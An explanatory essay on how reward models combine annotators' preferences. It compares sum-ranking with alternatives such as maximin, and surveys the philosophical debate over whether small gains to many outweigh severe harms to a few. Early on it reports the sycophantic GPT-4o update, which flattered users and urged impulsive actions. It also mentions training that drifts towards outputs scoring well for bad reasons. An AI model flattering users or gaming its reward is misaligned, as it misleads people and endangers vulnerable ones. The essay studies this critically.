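# Non-additive aggregation of preferences in reward models, and the problem of small gains outweighing severe harms

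## What are sum-ranking and reward models?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers fit it to people's judgments of sample outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Because many people supply the judgments but the model returns a single score, fitting it means settling their disagreements somehow. Economists and philosophers have long studied the similar problem of aggregation, which is how to combine what is good for each person into one ranking of outcomes for everyone. Utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. An old objection is that small gains to enough people can then outweigh a severe loss to a few.

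OpenAI made roughly this kind of choice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. The small number of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI conceded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it withdrew the update. Most people find an agreeable chatbot a little more pleasant than a blunt one, but agreement may seriously harm someone in a manic episode. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, reports OpenAI's later estimate that around 0.07% of weekly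 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. That is an estimate of how many users may be vulnerable, not of how many the update harmed.

In an invented example with 10,000 users, 9,993 each gain one unit from an agreeable manner rather than a blunt one, and the other seven each lose 1,000 units. The gains total 9,993 units and the losses 7,000, so ranking the two manners by their totals puts the agreeable one first. A more severe loss only raises the number of users needed to outweigh it. If each of the seven lost a million units, seven million and one users gaining one unit each would be enough.

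### Utility and the three parts of utilitarianism

The units in this example are utilities. A person's utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves that person. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) treats it as an index of well-being over a whole life. An aggregation rule turns many people's utilities or preferences into one ranking of outcomes.

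The economist Amartya Sen divided utilitarianism into three claims, which Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, set out. Consequentialism is the claim that we should choose actions by the goodness of the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the people in it. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in state x, and W(x) is the goodness of x, then for some function F

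W(x) = F(u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)).

Sum-ranking is the further claim that F is plain addition:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

The objection about small gains and severe losses applies only to sum-ranking. If we keep the first two claims but let F be the smallest utility in the list, we get maximin, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. If all 10,000 users have a utility of 2,000 under the blunt manner, while under the agreeable manner 9,993 have 2,001 and seven have 1,000, maximin ranks the blunt manner first. Both rules choose actions by their results and use the same list of utilities, so they differ only in F. Sen and Williams give maximin as a case of consequentialism and welfarism without sum-ranking. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) objects specifically to using the total, because even the minutest gain in the sum then outweighs the most blatant inequality.

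The objection to adding is that it lets other people's gains offset a person's loss. Philosophers appeal here to the separateness of persons, the claim that a loss in one life is not made good by gains in other lives. Adding does take account of how bad the loss is, since the figure of 1,000 already reflects that. Critics also charge utilitarianism with neglecting rights, or a person's autonomy and integrity, but those are complaints about welfarism and consequentialism, and they would apply to maximin too.

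### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models central to chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps: get a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check, and Lambert calls RLHF one component of a larger process. The early system InstructGPT is still a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its training in detail.

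OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They first wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. Then, for each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine model outputs. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine outputs give 36. The resulting dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and makes the chance that a judge prefers y to y′ a logistic function of the difference:

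P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The reward model is a language model altered to output one number instead of text. Training adjusts it to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only these differences affect the fit, so we could add ten points to the score of every response to a prompt and fit the data equally well. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of −3 does not mean that a response leaves anyone badly off.

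In the last step the system answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process drifts towards outputs that score well for bad reasons, because the reward model is only an approximation, and a poor one far from the responses it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. If π(y|x) is the probability that the system in training gives to an answer and π₀(y|x) the probability under the starting model, training maximises the average of

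r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and λ sets how heavily drifting is penalised. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, which in this notation makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ). With λ at 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e⁵, or about 148. An error in combining people's judgments that changes the scores only slightly can therefore change the system's behaviour a lot.

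### Where disagreement becomes noise

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score that applies to all annotators. Suppose that 70 of 100 comparisons favour response A over response B. The annotators may all share the same uncertain preference, each picking A seven times in ten, or 70 of them may firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. The fitted score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in both cases. But the model's usual interpretation fits only the first case because, as Halpern and colleagues put it, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common ground truth.

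That assumption is fair when people are trying to spot the same thing, such as an arithmetical slip, but not when they want different things. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in preference. They also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the scores carry over to similar people. However, this test would not reveal a minority with different preferences if its members were spread evenly across the five groups, and the contractors had all passed the same screening test.

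The strength of a preference is mostly lost as well. Annotators often mark it on a graded scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the size of the preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems discard more information by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model, which makes a 70–30 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

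Under ideal conditions, a reward model's fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative, which is closer to a count of votes than to a sum of utilities. If the seven users who stand to lose 1,000 units had been annotators, each comparison they made would have weighed the same as a comparison by someone with one unit at stake.

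### Whose judgments, and judgments of what

Annotators supply the comparisons, while stakeholders are all the people the system's behaviour affects. For InstructGPT the two groups barely overlapped. Contractors judged the responses, but customers had written most of the prompts, and the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues describe the system as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Other stakeholders neither write prompts nor judge answers, such as someone a user wants help confronting. Annotators need not be human. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts AI feedback and automatic checks among the sources of preference labels, and according to Lambert the balance of human and AI data behind the latest models is unknown. An aggregation rule could therefore treat every annotator impartially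 and still give no weight to most of the people affected.

Thumbs-up buttons narrow this gap by turning users into annotators, but they don't address the difference between preferences, meaning what people would choose, and welfare, meaning how well things go for them. A man in a manic episode may well click thumbs-up on the reply that endorses his plan to spend his savings. Blackorby and colleagues warn that a person's utility may not match his actual preferences, because people are sometimes irrational or ill informed, and because they also care about others. Ng (1990) distinguishes "preference welfarism", where the function F takes preferences as inputs, from "welfare welfarism", where it takes welfare or happiness.

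Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, argues that Sen misdescribed the classical utilitarians, because Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick wanted to maximise happiness and none of them made the fulfilment of desires the ultimate standard. Her quotations support this reading of their definitions. But her objection concerns what utility measures and does not affect sum-ranking, since the Sidgwick she quotes still asks for the greatest amount of happiness on the whole. The distinction between happiness and the fulfilment of desires matters in practice for reward models, because comparisons are direct evidence of what annotators prefer and at best indirect evidence of anyone's welfare.

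### Two senses of "non-additive"

A rule is non-additive in the broad sense if it does anything other than sum utilities. It is non-additive in the strict sense if there is no function g of each person's utility such that the rule ranks outcomes by g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ). Several well-known rules are non-additive only in the broad sense.

| Rule | Ranks outcomes by | Non-additive in the broad sense | Non-additive in the strict sense |
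|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-ranking | The total of utilities | No | No |
| Prioritarianism | The total of g(u), with g giving more weight to gains for the worse off | Yes | No |
| Nash welfare | The product of (positive) utilities, equivalent to the total of their logarithms | Yes | No |
| Maximin | The utility of the worst-off person | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | The worst-off person, then the next worst off in case of a tie, and so on | Yes | Yes |
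| Generalized Gini rule | A weighted total in which the worst off have the largest weight | Yes | Yes |

According to a theorem from Blackorby and colleagues, the only welfarist rules for three or more people that satisfy four conditions are sums of g(u), with g continuous and increasing. First, small changes in utility must not cause jumps in the ranking. Second, it must not matter who has which utility. Third, a gain to one person with no loss to anyone else must count as an improvement. Fourth, when a change leaves some people unaffected, their level of utility must not affect whether the change is good. Every rule that is non-additive in the strict sense therefore violates at least one of these conditions. Leximin violates the first. Maximin violates the third, because it does not count a gain as an improvement when only a better-off person benefits.

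Gini rules violate the fourth condition. For example, a Gini rule for three people might multiply the lowest utility by five, the middle one by three and the highest by one. A change lowers Ann's utility from 4 to 3, raises Ben's from 5 to 7 and leaves Carl's the same. If Carl's utility is 0, the weighted total falls from 17 to 16, so the rule counts the change as a loss. If Carl's utility is 10, the total rises from 45 to 46, so the rule counts the change as an improvement, even though it doesn't affect Carl.

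## Why might small gains to many not make up for a large loss to one?

*What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives a standard example against summing. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting its broadcast of a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Scanlon thinks the station should help Jones, however many people are watching.

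If we sum utilities, whether we should help Jones depends on the size of the audience. Suppose Jones loses 10,000 units from the hour of pain and each viewer loses a hundredth of a unit from the interruption. An audience of 100,000 would lose 1,000 units in total, so summing favours helping Jones. At a million viewers, the two totals are equal. At two million, the audience would lose 20,000 units, so summing favours leaving Jones in pain until the match is over.

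We can set out the objection as an argument:

1. The station ought to help Jones at once, however many people are watching.
2. The pain lowers Jones's utility by a finite amount, and the interruption lowers each viewer's utility by at least some fixed amount, however small.
3. If the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of utilities, then for a large enough audience it is better to leave Jones in pain.
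4. The station ought to bring about the better outcome.
5. So if sum-ranking is correct, the station ought to leave Jones in pain when the audience is large enough. This contradicts premise 1, so sum-ranking is mistaken.

Premise 3 follows from premise 2 by arithmetic, and premise 2 is hard to deny once we measure pain and the enjoyment of football on one scale. Premise 4 is consequentialism. Someone who rejects it can still accept sum-ranking as an account of which outcomes are better, but hold that the station would be wrong to bring about the better one. Most of the dispute is about premise 1, which so far rests on our reaction to a single example. Philosophers appeal to the separateness of persons to explain why that reaction is correct.

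### From one life to many

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, traces utilitarianism to an analogy with how one person makes choices. A person may reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later, and the utilitarian asks why a society should not treat its members' gains and losses in the same way. To support the analogy, the utilitarian imagines an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, weighs them by their intensity and combines them into a single system. Choosing for a society then resembles a business owner deciding how to make the most profit. Rawls objects that this treats many people as one person, and concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

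On this analogy, the distribution of satisfactions matters only indirectly. The sum is the same whoever has them, just as a prudent person's total is the same whenever in his life they come. Rawls replies that the right principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing, and that a society consists of distinct people with separate aims. We should therefore not expect a principle that suits one person to suit a society.

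Rawls's objection requires the utilitarian to justify summing gains and losses across people, but it doesn't show that summing is wrong. He calls the analogy between one person's choices and a society's the most natural route to utilitarianism, but not the only one. He also allows that, at that stage of his argument, people who had to agree on principles for their society might still choose the principle of utility. A utilitarian who never relied on the analogy can accept his diagnosis and still ask why trade-offs between lives should differ from trade-offs within a life.

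Nozick (1974) argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that sacrificing one person for others differs from a person's sacrifice for their own good. When we go to the dentist to avoid worse suffering later, the person who suffers also benefits. But society consists only of individual people, with no "social entity" that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, and a person used for the benefit of others gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Nozick concludes that there are side constraints on action, which limit what we may do to a person whatever good would come of it, and that one of these prohibits aggression.

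His conclusion is a poor fit for the dispute about summing because it restricts what we may do without settling how we should rank outcomes. It also doesn't depend on the size or number of the gains, since it would forbid attacking one person even to spare another a much greater loss. And it does little to support rescuing Jones, because the people running the station wouldn't be attacking him, only failing to rescue him.

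Thomas Nagel's version, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), bears more directly on Jones. In a passage that Otsuka (2012) quotes in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Nagel complains that utilitarians settle conflicts between people by the same principles as conflicts among one person's interests. The chooser treats everyone's competing claims as his own, as if he would live all their lives as one life. Nagel thinks this distorts the claims. In a later essay, "Equality", he suggests looking at each result from each person's point of view and choosing the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable.

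Sen and Williams make a related complaint, that summing discards information about people. They write that utilitarians take no more interest in individuals than an analyst of national petrol consumption takes in individual petrol tanks. Adding utilities into one total loses both the identity and the separateness of the people who have them. Only the loss of separateness is special to summing, however, because maximin also ignores who has which utility. Its ranking stays the same if two people swap places.

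### Three claims about separate lives

These passages run together three claims that have quite different consequences.

One possible reason is that no single person enjoys the total gain. Taurek (1977) points out in *Should the Numbers Count?* that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine. That is true, but a utilitarian can accept it and still compare totals, just as a hospital can compare two years by the number of deaths in each, although no patient dies more than once. Nobody experiences five deaths either, so if Taurek's point were a reason not to add up small losses, it would equally be a reason not to add up deaths.

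Another claim is that we owe the loser compensation, and Jones would get nothing in return for his hour of pain. But if the station helps him, the viewers lose part of the match without compensation too, so a ban on uncompensated losses can't settle the case. A more modest claim is that we owe each loser a justification, addressed to him as an individual. We can tell a viewer that he missed some football so that a man could escape severe pain, but we can't point Jones to any one person who would have lost nearly as much as he did.

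That justification relies on the third claim, that we should compare people's complaints one by one. On this view, we find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weaker. In the example, Jones has a complaint of 10,000 units against waiting, and each viewer has a complaint of 0.01 against the interruption. Adding a million viewers would add a million complaints of 0.01, but the strongest complaint against the interruption would still be 0.01. Of the three claims, only this one supports premise 1 for an audience of any size.

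Scanlon builds pairwise comparison into his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve develops one version, the Complaint Model. He imagines a council that can either improve a park where a man walks his dog or remove a wall that blocks a woman's view of the sea.

| | Improve the park | Remove the wall |
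|---|---|---|
| Woman's utility | 49 | 79 |
| Man's utility | 52 | 48 |

Leximin favours the park, since the lowest utility is then 49 rather than 48. The woman must forgo 30 units so that the man can avoid losing four. In the Complaint Model, the strength of a person's complaint depends on how much she loses relative to her best option and how badly off she would be. Voorhoeve combines the two by measuring a complaint as the drop in the square root of a person's utility. The woman's complaint against the park is √79 − √49, or about 1.9. The man's complaint against removing the wall is √52 − √48, or about 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. If the man's utilities were 4 and 0 instead of 52 and 48, he would still stand to lose four units, but his complaint would be 2, so the council should improve the park.

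Voorhoeve nevertheless rejects the model because of a case about medical treatment. On an island, 900 people have a disease that worsens at a steady rate until they are treated. A team must drive round a one-way coastal road, reaching one patient a day. If it takes the short road to the coast, it reaches patient 1 on day 1, patient 2 on day 2, and so on to patient 900 on day 900. If it takes the long road, it reaches patient 900 on day 2, patient 1 on day 3, and so on to patient 899 on day 901. Patient 900 has a complaint of 898 days against the short road, while nobody has a complaint of more than two days against the long one. The model therefore favours the long road. Yet the long road makes the shortest wait a day longer, the second-shortest wait a day longer, and so on up to the longest.

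Here it seems right to let many small losses outweigh one person's large loss, so the case is a serious problem for anyone who always minimises the largest complaint. An important difference from Jones's case is that someone will wait about 900 days whichever road the team takes, and the choice mainly affects who that is. If the station helps Jones, nobody suffers severe pain. We can therefore accept Voorhoeve's verdict about the island and keep premise 1, but we then need a more complicated view than the Complaint Model.

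Pairwise comparison also differs in form from rules that score each outcome by its list of utilities, because how much a person loses depends on what the alternatives were. Voorhoeve gives three distributions among three people where pairwise comparison favors the second over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. He doesn't think this is irrational, because each comparison involves different losses. But a reward model could not reproduce these choices, because it gives each output a single score, and such scores can't produce a cycle.

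### Do numbers count when the losses are equal?

Taurek rejects counting the numbers even when each person stands to lose the same amount. He imagines having a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek denies that he must save the five. He says he would flip a coin to give each person an even chance, and would do the same if it were fifty people against one.

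Taurek begins by supposing that the drug belongs to David. He argues that David would do no wrong by keeping it, and that if we told David five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" If David may save himself, then someone else who owns the drug and cares about David may save him too. Taurek adds that a duty to save the five would be weak if merely liking David were enough to cancel it. When all six are strangers, Taurek's concern for each is about what that person stands to lose, and none of the five loses more because four others also die. We would rescue five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one because five are worth five times as much to us, but Taurek refuses to value people that way.

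He does let numbers matter indirectly. If islanders buy a rescue ship together and none of them knows where they will be in an emergency, they may all agree that it should save the larger group, because that gives each the best chance of being rescued. People who know they live at the thinly populated end of the island do not have that reason to agree.

The objection to sum-ranking doesn't need Taurek's view, because the losses in Jones's case are very unequal. His view also wouldn't require us to rescue Jones. Taurek says he is not arguing that we ought to spare the person whose pain is greatest, and he even thinks it permissible to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life. Parfit objects in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that when we can help without any sacrifice of our own, we ought to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Anyone who accepts premise 1 has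 to agree with Parfit, since otherwise the station would be free to spare a single viewer instead of Jones.

We can also take numbers into account without adding up people's claims. Scanlon and Frances Kamm argue that if we can save only one of two people, their claims balance. If we could save a third person along with one of them, his presence ought to make a difference, so it breaks the tie and we should save the two. No viewer's claim balances Jones's, so there is no tie for more viewers to break.

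Kamm and Scanlon think that treating people as equals commits us to the tie-breaking argument, but Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, disagrees. He argues that equal treatment requires only that it not matter who holds which claim. The argument must also assume that one more claim always breaks a tie. Under a rule that gives everyone a veto, people have equal standing, yet an extra vote on one side doesn't end a deadlock. Taurek can therefore reject the argument without treating anyone as an inferior. But a critic of summing can also consistently accept it, as leximin shows. If survivors have a utility of 50 and the dead a utility of 0, leximin favours saving the five over saving David, because that leaves one person at 0 instead of five. It also favours helping Jones, however large the audience, if he would otherwise be the worst off.

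### Unequal results and uncompensated losses

Suppose, though, that Jones has had an exceptionally good life, and that even after an hour of pain his lifetime utility would be far above every viewer's. Leaving him in pain would make the result slightly more equal, and leximin would favour the viewers. His complaint seems hardly any weaker, since he would still suffer severely so that other people could watch football. Inequality can't explain what is wrong here unless we compare people hour by hour rather than over whole lives. Inequality can also arise without a loss. If two people each have a utility of 40 and we raise one of them to 60, the result is less equal but nobody is worse off.

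Prioritarianism is a good test of this distinction, because its supporters give extra weight to gains for the worse off but still add gains together. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is hard because of how high you are, whether or not anyone else is lower down. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue against the view in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009) and develop the argument in *Equality versus Priority*. They start from Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one disabled child, who must choose between moving the family to a city with better medical care for the disabled child and moving to a suburb with better schools and open spaces.

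| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Sum-ranking favours the suburb. Prioritarians who weight utilities by taking their square roots favour the city, because their totals are about 13.99 for the city and 13.84 for the suburb. Many people would agree with them. Now suppose that the parent has only one child, who has an even chance of becoming disabled, and that the four utilities are the same. The child's average utility is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure utility so that a higher average means a better prospect for the person concerned, so the suburb is better for this child. But prioritarians who apply their weights to final outcomes get averages of about 7.00 for the city and 6.92 for the suburb, so they must choose the city, against the interests of the only person whose welfare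 is at stake.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think these prioritarians overlook two differences between the cases. A parent who chose the suburb for one child could later tell her that it had been the best bet for her, however things turned out. In the two-child case, the parent could not say this to the disabled child, because he never stood to gain from the suburb. The two children also have competing claims, while a single child's possible futures do not compete in that way. On this account, prioritarians mistakenly apply to one person a principle that suits a society, and utilitarians do the reverse.

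Porter (2012) replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* that prioritarianism is a reasonable response to the separateness of persons, and that at most it neglects the unity of a single life. His reply is fair in the case with two children, since prioritarians do give extra weight there to the child who will be worse off. But their reason for doing so is not that the children are separate people, and they would use the same weights if there were only one child. So a special concern for the badly off is not enough to capture the complaint about uncompensated losses.

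Prioritarians can avoid the trouble with the single child by applying their weights to each person's prospects instead of final outcomes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve respond with a case in which two children each have an even chance of becoming disabled, and the parent knows that exactly one of them will. The revised view favours the suburb because it offers each child the better prospect, 50 against 49.5. But in the suburb one child is certain to end up at 30 so that the other can have 70 instead of 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city, because the parent already knows that one child will be worse off and have a stronger claim, even though she can't yet tell which one.

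A developer choosing a chatbot's manner is in a similar position. In the earlier example, the agreeable manner severely harmed seven of the 10,000 users. If every user is equally likely to be one of the seven, each has an expected gain of about 0.3 units, so the developer could tell each of them that the agreeable manner was a good bet. But by Otsuka and Voorhoeve's reasoning, the developer knows before the launch that seven people will have a strong complaint. In practice, the risks are also unequal. Someone prone to mania is much more likely than other users to be among the seven, so the agreeable manner may be a bad bet for him.

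## What do defenders of summing reply?

A developer who tells every user that the agreeable manner is a good bet has taken the first step of a well-known argument for summing, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. His theorem starts from people's preferences among risky prospects and derives a sum of their utilities. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken summing for granted, and Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

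### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, explain its premises, which are roughly these:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. In other words, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.
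2. The ranking of lotteries for society as a whole has the same form.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good for society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum, a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and every weight is positive. To make the weights equal, we need a fourth premise, symmetry, under which it doesn't matter who has which utility.

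In outline, the proof starts from premise 3, which implies that a lottery's value for society depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two, and premise 2 implies that society's value is also halfway between its values for them. A function that always takes the halfway point between two inputs to the halfway point between their outputs is linear, so society's value is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

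These premises seem harmless, yet together they imply that the agreeable manner is better in the chatbot example. Suppose seven of the 10,000 users will be harmed, chosen by chance, with every user equally at risk. Each user then has a small expected gain from the agreeable manner, so everyone prefers it, and by premise 3 it is the better lottery. By symmetry, it makes no difference which seven users are harmed, so all the possible results are equally good. By premise 2, a lottery over equally good results is exactly as good as each of them. Each result, in which seven particular people are seriously harmed, is therefore better than the blunt manner.

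Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion in 1953 by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Rawls objected that such a person would be gambling with society's most basic institutions.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify using the population's average utility as the target that a reward model should learn. With a fixed population, ranking options by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by the sum.

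Sen objects that the premises of Harsanyi's theorem don't make its utilities a measure of well-being. The utilities are numbers constructed to represent a person's choices among lotteries. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that a person's well-being is the cube of their utility. Harsanyi's rule then adds the cube roots of people's well-being. If one outcome gives two people a well-being of 64 and 0, and another gives them 27 and 1, the outcomes are equally good under the rule, because 4 + 0 = 3 + 1, even though total well-being is 64 in the first and 28 in the second.

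Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks this dispute is mostly about words. She argues that terms such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to suggest one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) call Harsanyi's case incomplete but not flawed. To complete it, they assume an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by the classical sum, so their result answers Sen but gives no new reason to be a utilitarian. Whoever is right, Sen's objection does little to resolve the seven-user example, because enough small gains would still outweigh a severe loss if we added cube roots instead.

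It does matter for reward models, because the weights depend on the scales. If we halve all the numbers on one person's scale, we have to double her weight to keep the same ranking. In the model Aouad and colleagues use, every user's choices contain random noise of the same size, and this noise sets the unit of utility. A user who chooses consistently therefore has larger utilities than one who wavers. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to think that one such unit is worth the same to everyone, and people who compare two pieces of text are not choosing between lotteries.

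The economist Peter Diamond attacked premise 2. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin. By symmetry, either citizen having the good is equally good, so premise 2 implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the good to the first citizen. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi answered that if artificial randomisation had moral value, we would have to accept some very counterintuitive policies.

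Epstein and Segal agree with Diamond. They replace premise 2 with weaker conditions, one of which makes a coin toss between two equally good options better than either option when people disagree about which they want. Society's value must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂. It scores handing the good to one citizen at 1, and the coin toss, which gives each citizen an expected utility of one half, at 1.25. But their rule protects people from unfair chances more than from bad results. It keeps the Pareto condition, so when every user is equally at risk, it still favours the agreeable manner.

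Critics of summing have a stronger argument if they reject the Pareto condition itself. Everyone prefers the agreeable manner only because nobody knows yet who will lose, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the certainty that somebody will lose is what matters. Greaves allows that anyone who values equality between people in itself has a principled reason to reject the condition for lotteries. Anyone who does so must sometimes refuse people a gamble that they all want.

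### From headaches to a death

Another argument for summing needs no lotteries. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the claim that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. His simplest version has two comparisons and a rule for joining them:

1. A million broken legs are worse than one death.
2. Ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs.
3. If one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. This is transitivity.
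4. So ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death.

Anyone who doubts the first two steps can add more steps between them. Norcross suggests a chain that runs from death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches, with many more victims at each link. Rejecting a link means saying that some misfortune is worse than any number of slightly milder ones, which Norcross finds hard to believe anywhere in the chain. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but surely not worse than billions of headaches. If death is a special case, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

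Only transitivity connects the headaches at one end of the chain with the death at the other, so someone who rejects it can accept every link and still deny the conclusion. Norcross shows that a critic can't get the same result by assigning scores to misfortunes. The philosopher Larry Temkin had suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while the pain of a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. But if each misfortune in a chain from torture to hangnails is worse than the one before, the scores have to rise from 7, so the hangnail pain at the end can't score 1 or less. The same goes for a reward model's scores, so a developer who wants to block the conclusion has to reject at least one link.

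The more general form of the argument has a gap. Even if enough cases of any misfortune short of the worst would outweigh some worse one, the chain might never reach a death. Its steps could keep getting smaller, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., which never reaches 1. Norcross closes the gap by naming actual misfortunes, but he then has to defend each link separately.

The critic's more promising reply is to accept the links but reject the joining rule, arguing that one loss can count against another only if the two are close enough in size. Headaches could then count against a sprain but not against a death. Norcross thinks transitivity is too important to give up, since it is "deeply entrenched" and some people regard it as part of the meaning of "better than". He points out that someone forced to choose between the death, the broken legs and the headaches would find each option worse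 than one of the others.

### Everyday risk

People regularly accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences, and Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses this to build a shorter chain. He thinks most of us accept two judgments. The first is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we would then expect five deaths. The second is that the five million each running this risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

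Norcross makes a similar point about speed limits in an earlier article. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet most people think the country has no duty to impose one. If someone replies that it does, Norcross asks about a limit of 40 or 30, or a ban on private cars. A principle that forbids trading lives for convenience seems to forbid many ordinary activities.

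Norcross then looks for a morally important difference between speed limits and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects eight candidates. One is that we can't say in advance whom a higher limit will kill. He replies that a law ordering the execution of two randomly chosen people would be no better than a law that named them. Another is that drivers benefit from higher limits and choose to take the risk. He answers that traffic also kills children who had no say, and that pollution from faster driving kills people who may never go near a car.

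Norcross thinks the difference between killing and letting die doesn't help either. If killing is, say, a hundred times worse than letting someone die, then a hundred times as much convenience would justify it. If killing one person is worse than letting any number die, then we must let all of humanity die rather than kill one. People also have the intuition about headaches in cases where nobody kills anyone. Norcross imagines Fred, who passes a drowning baby while hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a whole town's headaches. Most people think Fred must stop, however large the town is.

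A critic can answer that speed limits differ from Fred's case in how the risk is spread. We can justify the speed limit to a driver by pointing to what she gains from it and to her own small risk, but we could not offer the baby a similar justification. Steuwer defends a form of contractualism that discounts a possible harm only by its objective risk, so a small chance of death gives a person a much weaker complaint than certain death. One could dispute how much of the risk of driving is objective and how much is just our ignorance of what will happen.

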